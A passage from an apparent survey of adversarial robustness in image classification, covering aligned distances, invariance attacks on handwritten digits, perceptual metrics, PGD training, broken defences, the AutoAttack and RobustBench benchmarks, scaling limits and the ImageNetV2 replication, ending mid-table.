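Training with a small radius leaves errors in practice. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, the four classifiers that often disagreed with people about artificial images had been trained against changes of up to 4/255.

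### Why an aligned distance is as hard to build as a classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance, the obvious remedy, is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

The proof shows how to build a perfect classifier from an aligned distance, and an aligned distance from a perfect classifier. For the first, suppose someone has an aligned distance for handwritten digits. They choose one example of each digit from 0 to 9, and give any new image the label of the closest example. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the example of a 7 than to the other nine. The distance and ten labelled images therefore make a perfect digit classifier, with no training.

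For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect classifier and defines the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, because 0 is less than 1. But at a radius of 0.5, a 7 can be changed into any other image of a 7, so testing robustness means testing whether a model recognises every possible 7. This is the same as testing whether the model agrees with the oracle, so the distance does not make that agreement any easier to measure.

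The lemma shows that a simple formula for similarity cannot completely define robustness unless the classification task is itself simple enough for a formula. Aligned distances do exist, since the second half of the proof constructs one. Finding one may still be feasible, because progress on classification is also progress on the distance.

The lemma also applies only to perfect alignment. A distance that ranks most pairs of pictures correctly may be very useful, and the lemma doesn't limit how good such a distance can be. An ordinary robustness test needs only a radius small enough that no permitted change alters the true label of a test picture, and a pixel distance can provide that. Every failure the test finds is then real, though it misses failures outside that radius.

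A perfect model of how similar things look to people would not be aligned either, because alignment depends on which category each image belongs to. Suppose we morph a 3 into a 5 in steps too small to see. At some step the label changes, even though the images just before and after it look the same. An aligned distance would have to place the last 3 further from the next image than from any other 3, however differently written.

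### The test on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether existing robust models make invariance errors on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Their program starts from a test digit and searches the training set for a digit of another class that is close to it in pixels, after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. One version copies only the strokes that matter, and its successful images differ from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. The other moves every pixel towards the chosen digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They made 100 images with each version. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits.

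Forty people then labelled the images, which were mixed with an equal number of unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Images | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 0% |
| A few pixels changed, by program | 55% |
| All pixels changed by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| All pixels changed by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
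| All pixels changed by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| All pixels changed by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The raters were reliable, since all of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The difference between 37% and 88% at the same radius means the program is a weak attack, so its results underestimate how many digits an attacker could turn into other digits.

One of the models came with a mathematical proof that it gives the original label to at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the program's images at that limit (the paper also gives the figure as 63%) and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, and people no longer gave those labels to many of the images. The model kept the original label on 96% of the program's images. A model that never changed its answer would have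 agreed with people about as often, so the 12% mainly reflects how often the handmade changes produced a new digit.

The comparison between models is therefore more informative. On the program's images that people relabelled at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. Few images met the 70% rule at this radius, so the percentages are rough, but every robust model also did worse than the ordinary network on the other two sets. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported the same effect in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

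Excessive invariance extends past the radius used in training, although robustness does not. A network trained at 0.3 resisted 92% of attacks at that radius but only 7% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than the ordinary network on invariance attacks of 0.3 and above.

A model can ignore such visible changes and still do well on the standard test because datasets leave out most of the images that people can label. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task. The first feature is +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct label. The second feature is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but the dataset's creators removed unusual cases, and in the remaining data it matches the label 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% accuracy, and no change below 1 can alter its answer. Yet a change of just over ½ to the first feature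 can flip the correct label. At a radius of 0.99, the classifier therefore has a robust accuracy of 99% by the usual measure, even though an attacker can make it disagree with the oracle on every input.

MNIST has features like this. Nearly all of its pixels are close to pure black or white, so a change of 0.4 leaves the black ones below 0.5 and the white ones above it. A program that rounds each pixel to black or white can therefore recover the original digit after any attack within that limit. If we said that a model which does this is right and the raters are wrong, because the original digit can still be recovered, robustness would no longer mean agreement with people, and we would need some other way to decide what an MNIST image shows.

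Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, though models trained at large radii were still worse than the ordinary network.

### How far the result extends beyond digits

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large changes. It also suits their attack, which needs images that can be compared pixel by pixel. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255, is about a tenth of the smaller radius in the MNIST experiment. They expect the same trade-off to appear in photographs once models can resist larger changes. People misread some CIFAR-10 photographs altered at larger radii.

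*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) provides some indirect evidence for this prediction. It compares CIFAR-10 models trained at radii of 8/255 and 16/255. At the larger radius, some altered frogs look partly like deer, but the standard method still trains the model to answer "frog". Clean accuracy fell from 81.12% to 64.93% with that method, and from 80.53% to 75.30% with TRADES. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to these contradictory labels. But larger changes also make training harder in general, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

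In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 pictures much more heavily without changing a network's answer. The network stayed almost fully confident in every picture, but a second network, trained separately, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered ones. Training against small changes gave no protection. Many of the pictures had become coloured noise, though, and only five people took part in the human test. The pictures mostly show a model answering confidently where people would see nothing to label. These are not invariance errors in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because an oracle would answer ⊥ to pure noise.

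Other evidence favours robust training. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated varied images that a network treats as equivalent and asked people to classify them. People recognised the images from a robust network significantly better than those from a standard one, although the robust network's images were still partly specific to that network. Robust training at small radii may therefore bring a model's invariances closer to human ones for photographs, even if training at large radii does the opposite for digits.

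### Radii that adapt to each input

One response to the forced choice is to drop the single radius. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) give an example with two pairs of points on a plane, where the points in each pair have different labels. The left pair is 0.2 apart and the right pair is 1.1 apart. A single radius cannot exceed 0.1 without making the regions around the left pair overlap, so it permits a boundary that passes needlessly close to one of the points on the right.

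Chowdhury and Urner propose that a classifier should keep its answer unchanged around each input for as far as the best possible classifier does. This best classifier gives the most probable label wherever data occur, and elsewhere it gives the label of the nearest region that contains data. Under this definition the best classifier is as robust as it is accurate, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. But nobody has this best classifier, and they note that the error under this definition cannot be estimated directly from data.

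Their practical version sets the radius around each training example to a fraction, such as half, of the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so that regions with different labels never overlap. They prove that if every input has one definite label, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example still approaches perfect accuracy as data accumulate, even after they add random points from these regions to its training set.

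The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that this radius can be far too large for images. In MNIST, the two closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart in L∞, so every digit would get a radius of at least half that, about 0.37. People already relabelled 21% to 26% of the altered digits at 0.3. For CIFAR-10, the smallest radius would be 27/255, more than three times the usual one. A smaller fraction of the distance would avoid the problem, but the dataset does not show how small it has to be, because it does not record where between two examples people change their minds about the label.

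Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) make a similar proposal with more flexible shapes in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. The region around an input x contains every point that is closer to x than to any possible input of the other class. They prove that a classifier can give the same answer throughout each region without losing any accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier has larger regions everywhere. Standard nearest-neighbour methods approach this ideal as the amount of data grows, provided they use enough neighbours.

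Both proposals solve the problem of the single radius, but they keep the fixed distance, so the lemma still applies. The goldfinch photograph with a pineapple pasted in is almost certainly closer in pixels to the original photograph than to any real photograph of a pineapple, so a nearest-neighbour rule would still label it a goldfinch. The rule would label it correctly if the known pineapples included pasted ones, and in general if the true extent of every class were known. Adaptive radii therefore replace the problem of choosing a number with the problem of knowing where each class ends, which amounts to knowing the oracle's answers.

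### Distances learned from human judgements

The other response replaces the pixel distance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network. The network processes both pictures, and LPIPS compares its internal activations, written φ:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS distance with human judgement. Participants saw an original photograph and an altered one for a second each and said whether they were the same. The altered pictures came from seven kinds of attack, including recolouring and slight warping, at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with how often people noticed the change. This correlation is between averages, so it shows that LPIPS ranks types of attack well, but it is weaker evidence about individual pictures.

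Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a classifier to resist changes that are small in LPIPS. On a 100-class set of photographs, its accuracy was 32.5% when an attacker could choose among five kinds of attack, none of which the classifier had seen in training. Accuracy was 12.3% for a classifier trained on L2 changes and 0.5% for one trained on L∞ changes. But they also designed an attack that searches within the LPIPS radius, and it reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. On CIFAR-10, their most resistant classifier was 9.8% accurate against that attack.

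The lemma does not directly apply to this approach, because Laidlaw and colleagues are not trying to build an aligned distance. They separate changes that people cannot notice from changes that leave the class the same, and address only the first group. Judging whether two pictures look identical depends on vision and requires no knowledge of the classes. However, the test leaves out visible changes that don't affect the class, such as a sticker on a road sign. Such changes are an obvious choice for an attacker who doesn't need to hide.

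*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) presents a classifier very similar to the one in the lemma's proof. It stores learned examples, called prototypes, for each class and gives a picture the label of the prototype nearest to it in LPIPS. If the nearest correct prototype is at distance a and the nearest wrong one is at distance b, no change smaller than (b − a)/2 in LPIPS can alter the label, so robustness can be proved rather than only tested. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and a guaranteed 40.5% under LPIPS changes, compared with 9.8% for Laidlaw and colleagues.

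With an aligned distance, a single example per class would have given 100%, so the 80.3% roughly indicates how far LPIPS is from alignment, even with prototypes chosen by training. The classifier's accuracy also fell quickly under ordinary pixel changes, to 49% at a radius of 1/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. People barely notice changes of 8/255, so LPIPS must assign large distances to some nearly invisible changes. Voráček and Hein leave open whether robustness in LPIPS carries over to other kinds of change.

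Addepalli and colleagues wanted to train on large changes that leave the label the same, so they needed a distance that separates these from changes that alter the label. They found that standard LPIPS could not do this, but a version based on an adversarially trained network could. For changes that do alter the label, they used the prediction of the model being trained as a stand-in for the oracle. They report better results than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255, but their method relies on a partly robust model for the judgements that the distance was meant to provide.

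A learned distance is also a neural network that someone can attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests several such distances against people's judgements of which of two pictures is more like a third. A distance based on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, matched the human choice 85.1% of the time. When an attacker could change the third picture by up to 4/255, this fell to 0%. *LipSim* (2023) offers a distance with a proven limit on how much small changes can affect it, though Croce and colleagues find that it is considerably less accurate on unaltered pictures.

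To address this, Croce and colleagues trained CLIP's image network to resist small pixel changes. This raised the distance's agreement with people to 91.1% on unaltered pictures and 71.8% under attack. Robust training rarely improves ordinary performance, and the result suggests that better perceptual distances are possible. On a second set of human judgements, however, the improved distance agreed with people only 20.3% of the time under attack. The training also required a definition of a small change, and Croce and colleagues used a fixed L∞ radius of 4/255, the kind of limit that perceptual distances were supposed to replace.

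## Benchmarks of worst-case accuracy under small changes

Despite the problems with pixel distances, most published measurements of robustness report robust accuracy at a fixed pixel radius, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the usual robust risk into a training objective. They look for the network parameters θ that solve

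min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change. The outer minimum is the developer's task of choosing parameters that keep this worst loss small on average. If the worst loss on a picture is close to zero, no attack limited to permitted changes can make the network misclassify it.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

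1. Add a random change within the radius to the picture.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now further than ε from its original level, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with α as the step size,

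x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)) ).

For CIFAR-10, they trained with seven PGD steps of two brightness levels each. A colour value that starts at level 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient points upwards, the next move takes it to 109, and it is then clipped to 108. The older attack by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moves every value by the full eight levels at once, using only the gradient at the original picture. PGD is usually stronger because the gradient changes as the picture changes, and PGD recalculates it at each step.

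In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack on every batch of training pictures and adjusts the network to give the altered pictures their original labels. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained this way, classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design trained normally. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% under twenty.

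The attack used in training also matters. Networks trained on single-step attacks at this radius resisted those attacks but had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained with PGD gave every picture the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered pictures.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures to check whether it was missing much worse changes. The final losses were all similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but they accepted that rare, much worse changes could still exist.

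### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The same network scored 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8% under different attacks. An attack may fail only because its search was poor, so each score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* (2020) that calculating the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Mathematical proofs of robustness give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure, especially for networks not trained with such a proof in mind.

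*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because a defence works only if no attack can get past it. Passing random tests is poor evidence that no such attack exists. A system that fails on one input in a billion has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

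A claim of robustness is testable only if it comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. An attack made with this knowledge is called a white-box attack, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes are a poor match for real attacks, but argue that a model that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

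### Defences that failed under stronger tests

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly showed that published defences were much weaker than their developers had reported. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) examines whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Attacks designed for each combination defeated every combination with small changes to the input, and the combinations were not much harder to defeat than the individual defences.

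*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". Such a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the model's errors in place.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value before passing the picture to the network. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the picture through the whole defence but calculating the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. Rounding barely alters a picture, so the resulting gradient is accurate enough to guide the attack.

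Other defences alter the picture randomly before classifying it, and Athalye and colleagues attacked these by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A few defences run the picture through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. For these, they rewrote the problem using other variables so that the attack could avoid those calculations.

These methods completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. Without added adversarial training, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the rest. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy at the usual radius, and the other kept 15% at about half that radius.

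Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence is obfuscating gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss.
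- A larger radius does not make attacks more successful.

Each of these results would be impossible if the attacks worked properly. A related check uses a radius of 0.5, half the brightness range. At that radius an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, so no model can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7.

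A defence can show none of the signs of obfuscated gradients and still be unsound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but later researchers often treated a defence that showed none of them as safe. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this habit, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item on their own, longer checklist, which includes tests such as doubling the number of attack steps to see whether more attacks succeed.

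Almost no new defence papers included adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence in question, in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, in most cases to that of an undefended or otherwise ordinary baseline model. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Several had combined their defence with adversarial training and produced a less robust model than adversarial training alone would have.

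Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not mean that every published defence fails. But they chose them before running the attacks, and all thirteen papers had passed peer review. A developer's own test was therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when it included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

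### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) automated as much of the testing as they could. They attributed many inflated robustness results to two weaknesses of ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD).

The first problem is the fixed step size, which the tester must choose and which strongly affects the result. The revised version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or progress has stalled, then continues from the best point so far.

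The other weakness is the usual loss function, cross-entropy, which stops working when a model is extremely confident. Suppose a network's scores for three classes are 10, 8 and 5, and the class with 10 is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 100 never changes which class wins, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the gap between the top two scores is now 200, and a computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero and PGD cannot move. Croce and Hein's replacement, for a picture that the model still labels correctly, is

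loss = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. It equals −0.4 for the original scores and −0.4 for the multiplied ones, so the attack works equally well on both.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps against defences that obfuscate gradients. AutoAttack runs the four in turn, and each attack tries only the images on which the previous attacks failed.

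Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence, since an attack designed specifically for that defence may lower accuracy further.

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its organisers run the attack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. They flag results that look unreliable, and they add the lower score if anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model. The radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It is 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

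The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture, because such models can defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable scores for fewer defences. The remaining models' scores seem fairly stable. For example, the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its developers added another strong attack.

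### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary models, a comparison that developers of robust models rarely make. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

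The table gives the most robust model on each leaderboard. It also gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between all the robust models and two kinds of ordinary model.

| Leaderboard | Models | Robust accuracy of top model | Clean accuracy of top model | Average gap to best ordinary model | Average gap to ordinary model of matching design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
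| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary models often have more advanced designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design where possible. About half of these matches are approximate, because nobody has published the ordinary accuracy of the exact network. With exact matches only, the average gap is 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 14.0 for CIFAR-100. These comparisons still do not hold the training data constant. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used extra data, which tends to raise clean accuracy, so the gap may understate the loss from adversarial training for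 them.

Making a model robust now reduces its clean accuracy less than it used to. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Whether some loss is unavoidable depends partly on how an error is defined, but all current methods reduce clean accuracy on average. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and do little harm.

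The 75.28% model uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. When a feature's value for a picture is close to that feature's average over the training pictures, the modified network ignores the difference. This removes many of the small variations that an attacker could exploit. A network with the same basic design scored 73.71% without this step. Ignoring small differences also removes some of the gradient information that attacks use, so part of the gain could come from making adversarial inputs harder to find. Square Attack partly guards against this because it does not need gradients.

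*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports gains in clean and robust accuracy from using an image generator's internal representations as an extra training signal. But when Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so 75.28% was still the leaderboard's record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### How far scaling could raise the score

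Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why robust accuracy on such a simple dataset was still so far below 100%. They first tested whether researchers had just used too little computing power. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures, which came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the results to a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

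L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the artificial pictures, so they could estimate the result with perfect ones. Even with perfect pictures and unlimited computing power, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

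The scaling law indicated that the previous record-holder was too large for its training budget. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computing, scored about one point higher. The study's best network, trained on 500 million pictures, reached a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, up from the previous record of about 71%.

Further progress by the same route would take an extremely large amount of computation. Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much as an ordinary training step, mainly because the developer has to run a ten-step attack on every picture. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network took just over 10²¹ operations, nearly a billion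 times fewer. Such a large extrapolation is very uncertain, and it assumes that the kind of network and the training method stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues call for research on more efficient methods, which could require much less computation.

### Images that people also misread

A limit of 90% might reflect a flaw in the scaling law or in the benchmark. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the altered versions and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. The people then labelled the originals. All three belonged to the research team, so they knew the study's purpose, and three raters are too few to show how people in general would do.

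The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 pictures, which had not fooled the network. On that assumption, the average person would be right on 90.46% of all 10,000 altered pictures. That figure is close to the limit the scaling law predicts. They conclude that an L∞ attack at 8/255 sometimes changes what a picture shows.

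An altered picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of them, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. For example, one altered horse no longer looked like a horse to the raters. The other 61% showed no clear object.

Bartoldson and colleagues often say that about 10% of the altered pictures are invalid, but the actual share is 7.3% (727 out of 10,000). The 10% is the average person's estimated error rate, which is 9.54%, or about 954 mistakes per person. The published percentages imply that about 626 of these mistakes were on invalid pictures and about 328 were on valid ones. A picture that one person misreads can still count as valid because other raters recognised it. The average person also gave the original label to about 101 of the invalid pictures,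 usually with little confidence.

Some of those mistakes had nothing to do with the attack. The average person correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered pictures. If accuracy was 25% higher on the originals, people still mislabelled more than one in ten of them. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and often blurry, and a network is more likely to fail on the ones that are hard to recognise. The 90.46% therefore reflects both the attack and the ordinary difficulty of the pictures. It could also be too high, since nobody checked how people would label the other 7,371 pictures.

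Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark. Doing so raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 correct answers out of 9,273) and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points.

The correction can only raise the network's score, because the raters checked only pictures that the network got wrong. Some of the 7,371 pictures it got right may now look like something else to people, and the benchmark would count these invariance errors as successes. An unbiased correction would require people to label a sample of the 7,371 too.

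The list of 727 also applies to only one network. AutoAttack adapts its changes to the model it is attacking, so the same photograph may become unrecognisable in a test of one model and stay clear in a test of another. If each model's invalid pictures are removed separately, the models are no longer tested on the same photographs. A shared list would remove some photographs from a model's test even though the versions altered for that model were valid. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid pictures, but a program would need the labelling oracle's judgement to tell reliably which pictures are valid.

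## Benchmarks of accuracy on unusual but unplanned inputs

Most of the odd inputs that a model meets in use come from bad weather, cheap cameras or a change of surroundings, and nobody chose them to make it fail. For such inputs, the average result may matter more than the worst one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

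E over c [ Pr( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

where x is a picture, y is its label, and c is a corruption such as blur or snow, drawn about as often as it occurs in the real world. Robust accuracy instead takes the worst permitted change to each picture. Both measures keep the original label.

It is hard to choose which changes to inputs a benchmark should average accuracy over. A radius of 8/255 defines a precise set of changes, but there is no formula for which changes will occur in practice or how often.

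### Collecting the test set again

The mildest change is a new test set from the same source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedures that produced the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They drew new pictures from the original sources, gave the labellers the original instructions, and kept 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for the new ImageNet set, called ImageNetV2.

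Every model was less accurate, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model of the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, chance would shift accuracy by only about one point in either direction.

An obvious suspect was overfitting to the old test sets, since researchers had spent a decade choosing models by their scores on them. If that were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was close to

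new = 1.69 × old − 72.7%,

so a model with 90% on the old test would get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would get about 88%. The ranking of the models barely changed.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they do not present it as the true explanation. Each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, accuracy is

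Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take some invented numbers, with σ = 0 for simplicity. Raising μ from 0 to 0.4 lowers a classifier with skill 1 from 84% to 73%, but one with skill 2 only from 98% to 95%. A slightly harder test is therefore enough to produce drops that shrink as models improve.

The new pictures were probably harder, because of how people had selected them. For ImageNet, at least ten crowd workers saw each candidate picture and marked whether it showed a given class. The share who said it did is the picture's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same candidates, using different rules for selection frequency. In the original test set, it averaged 71%.

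| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers selected the picture | 85% | −3.2 |
| The most frequently selected pictures | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets had correct labels, but average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. The main reported drop in accuracy was measured on the first set, which looked like the fairest match.

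*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the match was worse than it looked. A frequency measured with about ten workers is noisy, so a picture can reach 70% by luck. If the new candidates were worse on average than the original pictures, a larger share of those that reached 70% did so by luck. Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to pictures that show several things with their own ImageNet classes. The new set has more of these pictures, and the standard score accepts only one class for each.

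### How people did on the same pictures

If the new pictures were simply harder, people should do worse on them too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this. Three of the researchers first reviewed every answer that 72 models had given on about 40,000 pictures and recorded all the valid ones. In the original test set, 18.2% of the pictures had more than one valid label. For example, a photograph of a desk might also show a screen, a keyboard and a mouse.

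Five people then practised on other ImageNet pictures, using a labelling guide that grew to 400 pages, and classified 1,000 pictures from each test set. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
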